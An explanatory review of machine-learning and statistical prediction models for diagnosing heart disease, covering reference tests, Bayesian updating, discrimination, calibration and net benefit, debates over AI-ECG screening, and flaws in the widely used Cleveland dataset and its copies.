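# Machine-learning diagnosis of heart disease: the clinical evidence on prediction models and decision support

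## How heart disease is diagnosed and how a prediction model is judged

Heart disease covers conditions that narrow the heart's arteries, weaken its muscle, disturb its rhythm or damage its valves. Doctors diagnose it by taking the patient's history, examining the patient and then running tests. The simplest test is the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. One of the most demanding is coronary angiography, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube to the heart, injects dye and films the arteries by X-ray.

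Since the 1970s researchers have also built prediction models, which use facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a particular heart condition now, or will have a heart attack or die of heart disease within a given number of years. The early models were tables and regression equations. Newer ones use machine learning, in which a computer works out the formula from the records of past patients, often many thousands. These models can use whole electrocardiograms, heart sounds and images as well as age and blood pressure.

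Researchers check these models by comparing their output with a reference standard, a test whose result they treat as correct. Each of the main heart conditions has its own reference standard, and some are more reliable than others.

### The main conditions and the tests that confirm them

In coronary artery disease, fatty deposits narrow the arteries that feed the heart muscle. The narrowing can cause angina (chest pain on exertion), and a clot on one of the deposits can cause a heart attack. Coronary angiography is the traditional reference standard for diagnosis, and disease is usually called "obstructive" when at least one vessel is narrowed by at least 50%. *A clinical prediction rule for the diagnosis of coronary artery disease*, which tested an older model on patients from 14 hospitals, uses this threshold, as does the Cleveland dataset, a public file of patient records on which many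 machine-learning models have been trained. The threshold is a convention, and a patient with a 45% narrowing counts as free of disease. Andreotti, Thiele and colleagues (2026) point out in *Great debate* that angina can also come from spasm or from disease of the smallest vessels, neither of which shows up as an obstruction. Angiography is also invasive, so most patients have other assessments first. The European Society of Cardiology advises a stepwise approach, starting with a clinical evaluation, followed by an ultrasound scan of the heart (an echocardiogram) and then a CT scan of the coronary arteries.

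In heart failure, the heart no longer pumps or fills well enough, and patients become breathless, tired and swollen with fluid. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) estimates that 1–3% of adults have it and that fewer than 60% of patients are alive five years after diagnosis. No single test confirms heart failure. Biegus and Ponikowski (2026) explain in *The second universal definition of heart failure (2026). What's new?* that an international definition issued in 2026 relies on several suggestive features taken together. A normal blood test does not rule the condition out.

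Most model builders instead use the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, which an echocardiogram measures. Its cut-offs also differ between definitions. The 2021 definition split patients at 40% and 50%. The 2026 definition calls those cut-offs arbitrary and gives none between reduced and preserved ejection fraction, while the European guidelines from the same summer use a single cut-off of 50%. A model trained to find ejection fractions of 40% or less will therefore flag different people from a model trained to find anything under 50%, even if both are described as detecting heart failure. Many patients with heart failure have a normal ejection fraction, and neither model is trained to find them.

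Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke. Its reference standard is the electrocardiogram. According to *Irregular atrial arrhythmias shorter than 30 s*, European guidelines allow a doctor to make the diagnosis from a standard 12-lead tracing or from at least 30 seconds of the rhythm on a portable recorder. The rhythm can come and go, so a single normal tracing does not rule it out. This is one reason for the interest in AI-ECG, the name for machine-learning models that use an electrocardiogram to estimate the chance of a condition doctors may not see in the tracing.

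In valve disease, a heart valve opens too little or leaks. A doctor may hear a murmur, but an echocardiogram confirms or rules out the disease. Fabien Praz, a co-chair of the task force behind the 2025 European guidelines, told the European Society of Cardiology (2025) that valve disease "continues to be underdiagnosed and undertreated", which makes it a natural target for screening. Researchers often group it with diseases of the heart's walls and chambers as structural heart disease.

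All of this concerns diagnosis, which is whether a patient has the disease now. A prognostic model instead estimates whether an event such as a heart attack or death will follow within a stated period, often ten years. Researchers can check a diagnostic model as soon as the patient has had the reference test, but to check a ten-year prognostic model they need ten years of follow-up, or records that already cover it. A good estimate for diagnosis can also be a poor one for prognosis, and the reverse. *A 10-year prognostic model for patients with suspected angina* notes that many patients whose doctors judged their chest pain atypical or non-cardiac, because the probability of disease looked low, go on to have coronary events.

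### Updating a probability

George Diamond and James Forrester of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles gave cardiology the standard form of the idea that a diagnosis is a probability, which each new test result raises or lowers. In *Analysis of probability as an aid in the clinical diagnosis* (1979), they pooled the published literature to estimate how common coronary artery disease was in patients of a given age, sex and type of symptom. They then updated this estimate, called the pre-test probability, with the results of up to four tests.

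The symptom type depends on three features of the chest pain: it sits behind the breastbone, exertion brings it on, and rest or nitroglycerin relieves it promptly. Pain with all three is typical angina, pain with two is atypical angina, and pain with one is non-anginal. The updating follows Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability from the eighteenth century:

probability after the test = (prior × T) / (prior × T + (1 − prior) × F)

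Here the prior is the probability of disease before the test, T is the share of people with the disease who show this result, and F is the share of people without the disease who show it. The result changes the probability according to the ratio of T to F, so a result that is equally common in both groups leaves the probability unchanged.

*Application of Conditional Probability Analysis to the Clinical Diagnosis*, the follow-up study by Diamond, Forrester and colleagues (1980), gives the figures needed to try this out. In its table, a man in his fifties with atypical angina has a 59% pre-test probability of coronary disease. On an exercise test, his electrocardiogram shows a modest change (a depression of 1.0 to 1.4 millimetres in one segment). This change appears in 23.3% of people with the disease and 11.0% of people without it, so his probability rises to 75%. A scan with radioactive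 thallium then shows a patch of heart muscle that loses its blood supply during exercise and recovers afterwards. That finding appears in 70.7% of people with the disease and 6.1% of those without it, which raises his probability to 97%.

For a woman in her forties with non-anginal pain, the probability of disease before testing is 2.8%. The same abnormal exercise test raises it to about 6%, and the same abnormal thallium scan then raises it to 41%. She is still more likely to be healthy than not, even though these two results nearly confirm the diagnosis in the man.

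Diamond and colleagues checked the method on 43 patients who later had angiography. In the 31 with coronary disease, the average probability rose from 56% before the four tests to 94% after them, although 45 of the 155 findings, including symptoms, suggested no disease. In the 12 without disease, it fell from 25% to 7%. Five cardiologists estimated the probability from the same kind of data. On average they agreed well with the formula, but between 30% and 70%, where doctors most want help, their estimates differed widely from one another.

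This was a small group, and each patient's own doctor had chosen angiography, presumably after seeing the test results, so the patients do not represent everyone with chest pain. The calculation also assumes that the tests err independently. If the same condition can cause false positives on two tests, the second positive result adds less evidence than the formula implies. The paper treats this as a minor problem for its four tests, since each measured something physically different.

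Researchers soon put the method on a computer. Diamond, Staniloff and colleagues (1983), in *Computer-assisted diagnosis in the noninvasive evaluation of patients*, evaluated a microcomputer program that applied it to 1,097 patients. Today the program would be called decision support, which is software that gives a clinician a prediction but leaves the decision to them.

### What the performance measures measure

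The 1979 model also shows why one number cannot sum up a model's quality. *Clinical pre-test probability for obstructive coronary artery disease*, the pilot for a European trial named DISCHARGE, applied the model to 1,440 patients with stable chest pain at 25 sites. The model's central estimate was a 58.9% chance of obstructive disease, but 31.7% of the patients had it. The model still tended to give higher scores to patients with the disease than to those without it.

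Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to patients with the disease than to patients without it. Statisticians measure it with the AUC (area under the curve, or c-statistic), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The 1979 model had an AUC of 0.70 in the DISCHARGE patients, so it ranked 70% of such pairs correctly.

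Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the disease. AUC does not measure calibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all of its predicted probabilities by 100 would make even a woman at extreme risk appear safe, but the AUC would stay the same. They recommend a calibration plot, which compares predicted risk with the observed proportion of patients who have the disease across the whole range of risk, because a model can overestimate risk for some patients and underestimate it for others while its average prediction looks accurate.

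Andreotti and colleagues explain that the old model drifted because doctors now refer people at lower risk for chest pain tests, so disease is less common among those referred than it was in the 1970s. The current European model adds risk factors such as smoking and diabetes, and gives far lower probabilities. In the paper's example, a 53-year-old man with two of the three features of angina and four risk factors has a 59% probability of disease by the 1979 table and 17% by the new model. His CT scan showed a narrowing of 50–69% in one artery, but that does not prove the 17% wrong, since about 17 in every 100 such men should turn out to have the disease. The new model's AUC is about 0.75. The cohorts differ, so the comparison with 0.70 is loose, but recalibration seems to have improved these models more over 45 years than better ranking has.

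To make decisions from a model's predicted probabilities, someone must choose a threshold and send everyone above it for further tests. Four more measures then apply. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not. Van Calster and colleagues consider the predictive values more relevant in the clinic, because a doctor sees the model's result before knowing whether the patient has the disease.

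All of these figures depend on who the test patients were. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population as its training data. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place, time or setting, as the DISCHARGE pilot did. This second check exposes the kind of drift that made the 1979 table inaccurate.

### One test, two populations

If a test for a heart condition had a sensitivity and a specificity of 86%, and 1,000 people took it in a clinic where 8% have the condition, it would flag about 69 of the 80 people who have it and miss 11. It would also wrongly flag 14% of the 920 people who do not have it, or about 129. Of the 198 people flagged, 69 would therefore have the condition. In a general population where 1% have the condition, which is the low end of the European estimate for heart failure in adults, the same test would flag about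 147 of every 1,000 people, and about 9 of those flagged would have it.

| Per 1,000 people | 8% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 80 | 10 |
| True positives | 69 | 9 |
| Missed cases | 11 | 1 |
| False alarms | 129 | 139 |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 6% |

The test is the same in both columns, but the second has fewer ill people to find and more healthy people to flag by mistake. In practice, sensitivity often falls too, because the disease found by screening is milder than the disease seen in a clinic. Accuracy, the share of people the test classifies correctly, is 86% in both columns, so it hides this difference. A rule that called everyone healthy would reach 99% accuracy in the second column while missing every case.

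Is a positive predictive value of 6% too low? That depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the next step is an ultrasound scan, sixteen needless scans for each case found may be tolerable. If it is an invasive procedure, probably not. Net benefit, a measure from decision analysis, builds this judgement into the score. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the formula:

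net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n people, and p is the risk at which a work-up becomes worthwhile. The term p/(1 − p) is the weight given to a false positive relative to a true positive. A doctor who would investigate anyone with a risk of 10% or more accepts up to nine needless work-ups for each case found, so each false positive cancels one ninth of the benefit of a true positive. At a threshold of 5% the weight is one nineteenth, which *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains as meaning that leaving the disease untreated would be 19 times worse than treating someone needlessly. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from medical judgement about harms, and never from a search for the cut-off that makes the statistics look best.

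With p at 10%, the test in the clinic scores 0.069 − 0.129/9, or about 0.055, which is equivalent to finding 55 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. This is higher than the score of either strategy that requires no test. Working up nobody scores zero. Working up everybody finds all 80 cases but also leads to 920 needless work-ups, so it scores 0.080 − 0.920/9, or about −0.022.

In the general population, the test's net benefit is −0.007. Working up everybody would be far worse, at −0.100, but working up nobody has a net benefit of zero and is therefore better than using the test. Net benefit is above zero only when the positive predictive value is above p, and here the predictive value is 6% and p is 10%. This test breaks even when about 1.8% of people have the condition. For someone who thought a scan so harmless that a 5% risk justified it, using the test in the same population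 would be slightly better than working up nobody. People can therefore agree on every measured figure and still disagree about whether to use a model. It also means that no AUC is high enough in itself to make a model useful, as Van Calster and colleagues state explicitly.

### From accuracy to outcomes

Even net benefit only estimates what would happen if doctors acted on every flag and the work-up delivered the benefit assumed in setting the threshold p. Further studies have to test both assumptions, and the evidence for a model has three ascending levels.

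Accuracy is the lowest level of evidence. It covers discrimination, calibration and net benefit, all described above and preferably measured by external validation. Many of these studies exist because researchers can do them with stored records, without changing any patient's care.

The next level of evidence is whether the model changes clinicians' decisions. Researchers give the model's output to some clinicians and withhold it from others, ideally at random, then count the echocardiograms they order, the new diagnoses they make and the drugs they start. Even an accurate alert achieves nothing at this level if doctors ignore it or if it flags only patients they had already identified. The fair way to count is by intention to treat, which compares everyone in the groups to which the researchers assigned them, whether or not anyone opened the alert.

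The highest standard for a model is whether it improves outcomes, so that patients live longer, have fewer heart attacks or strokes, or feel better. More diagnoses do not guarantee better outcomes. In atrial fibrillation, for example, anticoagulant drugs prevent strokes but also cause bleeding. According to *Irregular atrial arrhythmias shorter than 30 s*, stroke risk is lower in patients who spend little time in atrial fibrillation, and the drugs' benefit outweighs the bleeding in those of them who have already had a stroke or score high for stroke risk. A model that detects many brief, low-risk episodes could therefore double the number of diagnoses but prevent very few strokes.

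Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues have shown that a prediction model can also become a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy while its accuracy figures stay good. For example, a model might predict poor survival after a valve operation for a certain group of patients. If surgeons then stop offering them the operation, more of them will die of the untreated valve, and the records will show high mortality in the patients the model marked as high-risk. The model's discrimination and calibration after deployment may look excellent, even though some of those patients would have lived with surgery.

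Only a comparison of patients treated with and without the model can show this. Such trials are slow and expensive because most patients in either group will have no event during the study. To gather enough events, cardiology trials often count major adverse cardiovascular events, a combined outcome that typically includes death from heart disease, heart attack and stroke. The definition varies between trials, so two trials that both report a fall in such events may have counted different outcomes.

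## Three views of what the models are worth, and where they disagree

Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence a model needs before doctors should use it, and about how much the existing models have. Developers of AI-ECG think hospitals should use their models widely now. Methodologists, the statisticians and epidemiologists who study how people build and test prediction models, think most published models are unfit for use with patients. Implementation researchers, who study how new tools fare in ordinary clinics, think a model's effect depends mainly on the care around it. Some of the disagreement arises because the developers are defending a handful of AI-ECG systems, several of which have been tested in trials, while the methodologists are judging the whole published literature.

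### The developers' case for wide use now

Pierre Elias, a cardiologist at Columbia University who directs work on AI at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system, led the team that built EchoNext, a model that looks for signs of structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram. "We have colonoscopies, we have mammograms," he said in a press release (NewYork-Presbyterian, 2026), but "we have not had equivalents for most forms of heart disease". An echocardiogram would find most structural disease, but it costs $1,000 to $2,000 in the United States (Tech Brew, 2021), so doctors cannot give one to everybody. Valve disease and weak heart muscle do lack a routine screening test. The gap is narrower for coronary disease, because doctors already estimate risk from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking.

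Developers see the models as a way to get more out of a test that patients already have. In HealthExec's *Mayo Clinic researchers use AI, EKG test to detect heart condition*, Mayo Clinic cardiologist Paul Friedman called the electrocardiogram a "ubiquitous, easily accessible, inexpensive recording in 10 seconds". To train a model, developers pair each stored tracing with the result of another test on the same patient, such as an echocardiogram. The computer finds the pattern, so nobody has to work out beforehand how the disease alters the tracing. Friedman told Mayo Clinic that one such model "can see signals that are hidden to humans". Clinicians at Mayo have used AI-ECG more than a million times.

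Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, compare this with what radiologists do when they read a scan ordered for one reason and notice a growth somewhere else. They call it opportunistic screening. The authors work at Taiwan's National Defense Medical University, and theirs is the fullest statement of the developers' case. It comes down to four claims:

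- Many people have serious heart disease that no doctor has found.
- Signs of it are present in a cheap recording that many of them have already had.
- Treatment does more good if it starts early.
- In trials, doctors who received a model's results diagnosed more disease.

If all four are true, patients lose years of treatment while hospitals wait for more evidence.

The third claim has the least direct support. Xiaoxi Yao, the first author of Mayo's EAGLE trial, told Tech Brew that with earlier detection "we can initiate prevention early to prevent the mortality". But EAGLE counted new diagnoses within 90 days, so it did not test whether earlier detection reduces deaths. Lin's group ran a Taiwanese trial of a different AI-ECG alert that did report fewer deaths, and their review relies heavily on it.

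Screening with electrocardiograms also has a poor record. According to Lin and colleagues, evidence from the US Preventive Services Task Force (an expert panel on preventive care) and a later survey indicated that conventional screening often led to costly tests and procedures without demonstrable benefit to patients. They reply that conventional readings mainly looked for conditions such as atrial fibrillation, while AI-ECG can also find a weak heart muscle, which leads to more illness and higher costs if doctors miss it.

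That answers only part of the objection, because looking for more diseases also produces more false alarms. Suppose ten models, each with a specificity of 95%, read one healthy person's tracing. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Real models share some features, so their errors overlap and the chance would be lower. Even so, Lin and colleagues warn that predictions from dozens of algorithms could overwhelm clinicians.

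They also argue that some false alarms are early warnings. In the study that introduced Mayo's model, people it flagged whose hearts were pumping normally were more likely than others to develop a weak heart over the next five years. Doctors could watch such people more closely or treat their risk factors sooner, but Lin and colleagues admit there is little evidence on how best to manage them.

The review also concedes that high diagnostic accuracy "does not inherently lead to better clinical outcomes". It notes that most prospective studies took place where the model was developed, and that when a disease is rare, most flagged patients don't have it. It says AI-ECG is likely to remain a research tool for predicting events years ahead unless developers can stop its accuracy from falling in new populations. Peter Noseworthy, EAGLE's senior author, said in Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates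 early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* that clinicians still have to work out how to use the technology without overburdening front-line staff.

Some of these advocates, or their employers, have money at stake. Elias founded Pathway Labs, the company behind EchoNext, and NewYork-Presbyterian has invested in it. Mayo has licensed its low-ejection-fraction algorithm to two companies. These financial interests don't refute the argument, but they make independent trials more valuable.

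### The methodologists' case against most published models

In *The Enemies of Reliable and Useful Clinical Prediction Models*, Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2026) call the state of applied prediction modelling "poor". They argue that researchers build many models with weak methods and never evaluate them, so the models have little effect on care. They want "fewer but better models", and more money for validation and for studies of how models affect care.

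Doctors act on a model's risk estimate, so a wrong estimate can lead to the wrong treatment. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why a model that was accurate in one hospital may be wrong in another: the patients differ, staff measure things differently, and both change over time. A successful external validation therefore shows only that the model worked in one place and period. This reasoning applies to every kind of prediction model.

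One of their examples is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers followed its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model overstated the risk by about a third at the start, and by the end it predicted almost three times the actual death rate. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so anyone who monitored only that figure would have missed the problem.

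Differences in measurement can be harder to spot. A deep learning model for hip fractures reached an AUC of 0.78 on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on personal characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from differences in which patients were sent to which machine. Electrocardiogram recorders also apply different filters, and Lin and colleagues caution that these can affect how well an AI-ECG model works elsewhere.

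More flexible algorithms have the same problems. In another of the 2023 paper's examples, researchers predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals with several methods. These included neural networks and logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that turns a weighted sum of patient characteristics into a probability. All the models overestimated the risk more as the years passed. Critics of machine learning also say that it seldom predicts better than regression on the same data. If they are right, hospitals that choose the newer models usually take on extra complexity without getting better predictions.

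Better checking would catch many of these failures, but the checks are often poor. Collins, de Groot and Dutton found that most of the published external validations they reviewed were badly reported and many left out calibration. Wynants, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, found inappropriate analyses in cardiovascular models in particular. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, warn that badly calibrated algorithms can be "misleading and potentially harmful for clinical decision-making", whether they use regression or machine learning.

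According to the 2023 paper, validation is never complete, but good results from tens of varied, recent settings would be important and reassuring. They would still not guarantee that a model works at the next hospital, so each hospital should test it on its own patients before using it, monitor it afterwards and update it when its predictions drift. Monitoring can also make a good model look worse than it is, because if doctors prevent heart attacks in the people it flags, it will seem to have overestimated their risk.

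The methodologists concede that some models are worth the effort, and they want more validation of "promising models" rather than more new ones. The poor quality of most published models is not evidence against a developer's model that has done well in several hospitals and in a trial. Some methodologists also accept models whose reasoning nobody can follow. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that trust in them should rest on rigorous validation and on studies of how they affect shared decisions between doctors and patients.

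### The case that the surrounding care decides

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, thinks his colleagues are "hung up on the performance of the model". In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022), he argues that a model helps patients only if three conditions hold. The model has to predict well and fairly, the hospital needs a policy on who acts on the prediction and enough staff and equipment to do it, and the action has to do more good than harm.

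Shah's team worked through an example outside cardiology, a model that predicts which hospital patients are likely to die within a year so that staff can talk with them about the care they want. The team estimated that a conversation with a patient who needed it would save about $8,400, and that one with a patient who did not would cost about $3,300. The programme therefore breaks even if about 28% of the flagged patients need the conversation, which Shah rounds to one in three. But delivering the conversation might take 21 steps, three people and seven handoffs within 48 hours, so the team simulated 500 hospital days to see how often staff shortages and early discharges would disrupt it. In the simulation, following up half of the discharged patients as outpatients secured 75% of the benefit. Shah says that without the simulation, the hospital might have expanded its inpatient service, which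 was less cost-effective.

The same reasoning applies to an AI-ECG alert. A model with a sensitivity of 86% would flag 86 of 100 people with an undiagnosed weak heart. If doctors acted on half of those alerts and four in five of those patients had their scan, 34 people would get a diagnosis. Raising the model's sensitivity to 96% would increase that to 38, while persuading doctors to act on 80% of the original model's alerts would increase it to 55. These rates are invented, but low response to alerts is common. Lin and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computer alerts.

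Researchers on TRICORDER, a British trial of an AI-enabled stethoscope in general practice, reached a similar view after the trial found no significant overall rise in heart failure diagnoses. Patrik Bachtiger, one of the trial's first authors, said in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that such tools can support earlier detection "but only if they are used and properly integrated into everyday clinical workflows". His colleague Mihir Kelshiker said use fell in some practices because the device added steps and did not work well with their record systems.

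Even when doctors respond, patients may not benefit. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 trials, five of them in cardiology. The main result was favourable in 70, but just over half measured diagnostic yield or performance as their main outcome. One trial tested a system that identified patients with atrial fibrillation at high risk of stroke, but doctors did not prescribe more anticoagulants as a result. Han and colleagues suspect that journals publish successful trials more readily than failed ones, and want future trials to prioritise outcomes that matter to patients.

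Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, argue that medical AI may raise costs considerably without improving outcomes, because its regulation, payment and business models do not fit together. For instance, a hospital paid for each echocardiogram could profit from false alarms.

These researchers see value in the models. Bachtiger says the stethoscope's algorithms performed well. Shah's example of a useful model is the standard US equation for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Doctors widely regard it as accurate, most institutions have a policy on the level of risk at which to prescribe statins, and the drugs are easy to obtain and help most people who take them. After an AI-ECG alert, by contrast, the patient needs a scan before anyone can choose a treatment.

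The emphasis on care can also give developers an excuse after a disappointing trial, since they can always say that the model worked and the clinic failed. In TRICORDER, the evidence for this claim is that doctors found more disease in patients they examined with the device. But doctors chose whom to examine, and they may have picked patients who already seemed ill. If the model had little to add, better workflow would not have helped.

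### The questions in dispute

Most of the disagreement concerns matters of fact, which studies could settle.

1. **How much does a high score on a public heart disease dataset reveal about new patients?** The methodologists' argument implies that it reveals little unless the data resemble the patients a doctor will see.

2. **Does machine learning predict heart disease better than established risk scores?** A fair test gives both methods the same patients and the same information. Any gain also has to be large enough to change some treatment decisions.

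3. **How accurate is AI-ECG, and does it stay accurate in hospitals that had no part in building it?** Developers need a yes here to justify wide use. Ranking may carry over even where calibration does not, in which case hospitals could correct the predicted risks with local data.

4. **Do alerts lead doctors to diagnose disease they would otherwise have missed?** EAGLE points one way and TRICORDER's overall result the other. The two trials used different tools in different health systems, so the contrast alone cannot show whether the model or the care around it made the difference.

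5. **Do patients live longer, or have fewer heart attacks and strokes?** Mayo Clinic's *AI-guided screening uses ECG data to detect a hidden risk factor* suggests that finding more atrial fibrillation could prevent stroke and death in millions of people. That depends on whether the patients a model finds benefit from treatment as much as those whom doctors find by ordinary means.

6. **Do prediction models improve the care of people who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain?** These patients already get rapid tests, so a model has to make treatment faster or let more people go home safely.

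7. **Do doctors make better decisions when they can see the model's answer?** Experts at Mayo Clinic present AI-ECG as a help to clinicians "without replacing clinical judgment". Yet EchoNext's developers, quoted by AJMC (2025), report that their model alone did better than cardiologists who had seen its results. If that holds in practice, doctors are overruling the model when it is right.

8. **What evidence do regulators, payers and hospitals require, before a model goes into use and afterwards?** Jain and colleagues think the incentives to measure real-world performance are too weak. If so, models could spread through hospitals while the earlier questions remain unanswered.

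## What accuracy on the public heart disease datasets measures

Many researchers train and test their heart disease models on the Cleveland dataset, a small file with the angiography results of 303 people whom doctors referred to one American hospital in the early 1980s. *A systematic review of machine learning in heart disease prediction* (2025) places it among the most frequently used datasets in the field, and some papers report accuracies above 98% on it. Such a score measures how well a model reproduces those 303 results, and is weak evidence of how well it would do on other people. In some papers the score is unreliable even for the 303, because the researchers used a faulty copy of the data or let information from the test patients into the training.

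### Where the data come from

The patients came to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio between 1981 and 1984 for coronary angiography. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) received their records in 1988 and keeps them in its dataset archive. According to *Heart Disease* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1988), the full file has 76 items per patient, but published studies use only 14 of them: 13 predictors and the outcome.

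Any doctor can record some of the predictors, such as age, sex, type of chest pain, blood pressure and cholesterol. Others require an exercise test, a thallium scan and an X-ray examination of the heart's main vessels, so a GP could not collect every predictor during an appointment. Angiography showed a narrowing of more than 50%, the file's threshold for disease, in 139 of the 303 patients (46%).

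The cardiologists who collected the data wanted to know whether a model built in one hospital would work in others. In *International application of a new probability algorithm* (1989), Detrano, Janosi and colleagues turned the Cleveland results into a formula for the probability of disease and applied it to angiography patients in Hungary, California and Switzerland. They compared it with CADENZA, a program that used Bayes' theorem and figures from published studies. Each error below is the average predicted probability minus the share of patients who had the disease.

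| Patients | Number | With disease | Error of Cleveland model | Error of CADENZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest | 425 | 38% | +10 points | +16 points |
| Long Beach | 200 | 75% | +5 points | +11 points |
| Zurich and Basel | 143 | 84% | −7 points | +2 points |

The model's risk estimates were inaccurate at every site, and adjusting for how common the disease was at each one would not have been enough to correct them. The model was built in Cleveland and overestimated the risk in Long Beach, even though the disease was far more common in Long Beach, which might be expected to cause underestimates. Detrano and colleagues still judged the model reliable and useful for patients with chest pain in places where disease was neither rare nor nearly universal.

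Doctors assembled the heart disease data for external validation, but machine-learning researchers have used it mainly for internal validation. They mostly kept the Cleveland patients and dropped the other three groups. According to UCI's notes, they had used only the Cleveland file when the notes were written. Hasan et al. (2024), in *Performance discrepancy mitigation in heart disease prediction for multisensory inter-datasets*, report that almost all studies still train and test on the same dataset, and that models do poorly when trained on one dataset and tested on another.

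The Cleveland patients also differ from the people a GP sees. A doctor had suspected heart disease in each of them strongly enough to order an invasive test, so people whom a doctor had reassured, or whose earlier tests looked normal, were much less likely to be included. As a result, nearly half the patients had the disease. Fewer patients in general practice have it, so a model's positive predictive value would be lower there.

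Referral can also distort the link between a symptom and the disease. Pattabhi (2026) found in *Typical Angina, Reversed* that 30% of the Cleveland patients without chest pain had coronary disease, compared with 18% of those with non-anginal pain. This is probably because doctors send people without pain for angiography only when something else looks wrong. Only 23 Cleveland patients had no pain, but the disease was more common in patients without pain than in those with non-anginal pain at all four sites. A model trained on these patients could learn that having no pain is a worse sign than having non-anginal pain, which would mislead a GP.

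### What 60 test patients can show

Researchers often hold back a fifth of the records for testing, which is about 60 patients in the Cleveland data. If a model classifies 54 of them correctly, its accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 95% by Wilson's method. That result is compatible with an error rate anywhere from one patient in twenty to one in five. Each patient accounts for 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, so a model that scores three points higher than one in an earlier paper may have classified two more patients correctly.

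Selection makes this worse, because people notice the best result. If 20 teams each had a model with a true accuracy of 85%, and each tested it on a fresh sample of 60 patients, the best of the 20 would more likely than not score 93% or higher. Thousands of people have tried models on the Cleveland data, all drawing their test sets from the same 303 patients.

Published accuracies vary widely, even when studies use the same patients and the same basic method. Hasan et al. list studies that applied random forests, a method that averages the answers of many decision trees, to the Cleveland data and reported accuracies of 77%, 83%, 89%, 95% and 98.5%. The differences must come from how the researchers prepared the data, tuned the models and chose the test patients, and from luck.

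Cross-validation makes better use of the data by testing the model on every patient. The researcher splits the patients into, say, five groups, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been tested once. With all 303 patients tested, the interval around an accuracy of 90% narrows to roughly 86–93%. That is still too wide to rank most of the algorithms people compare, and it applies only to patients like those in Cleveland.

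### Errors in the copies

Many people get the data from Kaggle, a website where users share datasets and compete to build models. In the master's thesis *Investigating Heart Disease Datasets and Building Predictive Models*, Simmons (2021) found that a popular Kaggle copy has the outcome codes reversed, so 1 means no disease and 0 means disease. The first clue was that younger people seemed more likely to have heart disease than older ones. The copy also labelled 70% of the people who had no angina during exercise as having heart disease, but only 23% of those who did. People had downloaded this copy almost 200,000 times by March 2021.

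A model trained on this copy, with its labels reversed, is as accurate as one trained on the original, because swapping the names of two groups does not make them harder to tell apart. But the effect of every risk factor is also reversed, and a patient the model labels "high-risk" probably has healthy arteries. New papers still repeat the error. *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks* (2026) reports 165 patients with heart disease and 138 without in the Cleveland file. The original has 139 with and 164 without, so the researchers almost certainly used a reversed copy.

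In November 2026 Pattabhi reported an older error, in UCI's documentation of the original data. The file stores chest pain type as a number from 1 to 4. The documentation gives 1 as typical angina and 4 as no symptoms, but the order is reversed. If the documentation were right, 73% of the Cleveland patients without symptoms would have had coronary disease, against 30% of those with typical angina, which contradicts decades of cardiology.

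Two checks support the correction. Detrano's group had published a regression for the Cleveland patients in 1986, and Pattabhi could reproduce its coefficients only by reversing the chest-pain codes. The raw records from the other three sites also show whether each patient had the three features of typical angina. In Budapest, 118 of the 123 patients who would be classed as asymptomatic under the documented codes had all three.

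Again the error hardly affects accuracy, because most algorithms use only the numbers, but it does affect what people conclude. Logistic regression made identical predictions with either set of labels, which helps explain how the mistake survived more than 30 years of benchmarking. Pattabhi took a random sample of papers that explain their models' predictions and mention asymptomatic chest pain, and could read 124 of them. Of the 32 that said whether a named type of pain raised or lowered risk, 25 got it wrong, and 22 of those errors trace back to the documentation. Nine of the 22 gave a medical reason, and one of them claimed that "asymptomatic chest pain is actually the most severe out of the four types". None of the 124 papers pointed out the reversal. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding for this audit, but when Pattabhi recoded 50 of the papers, the overall results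 were similar.

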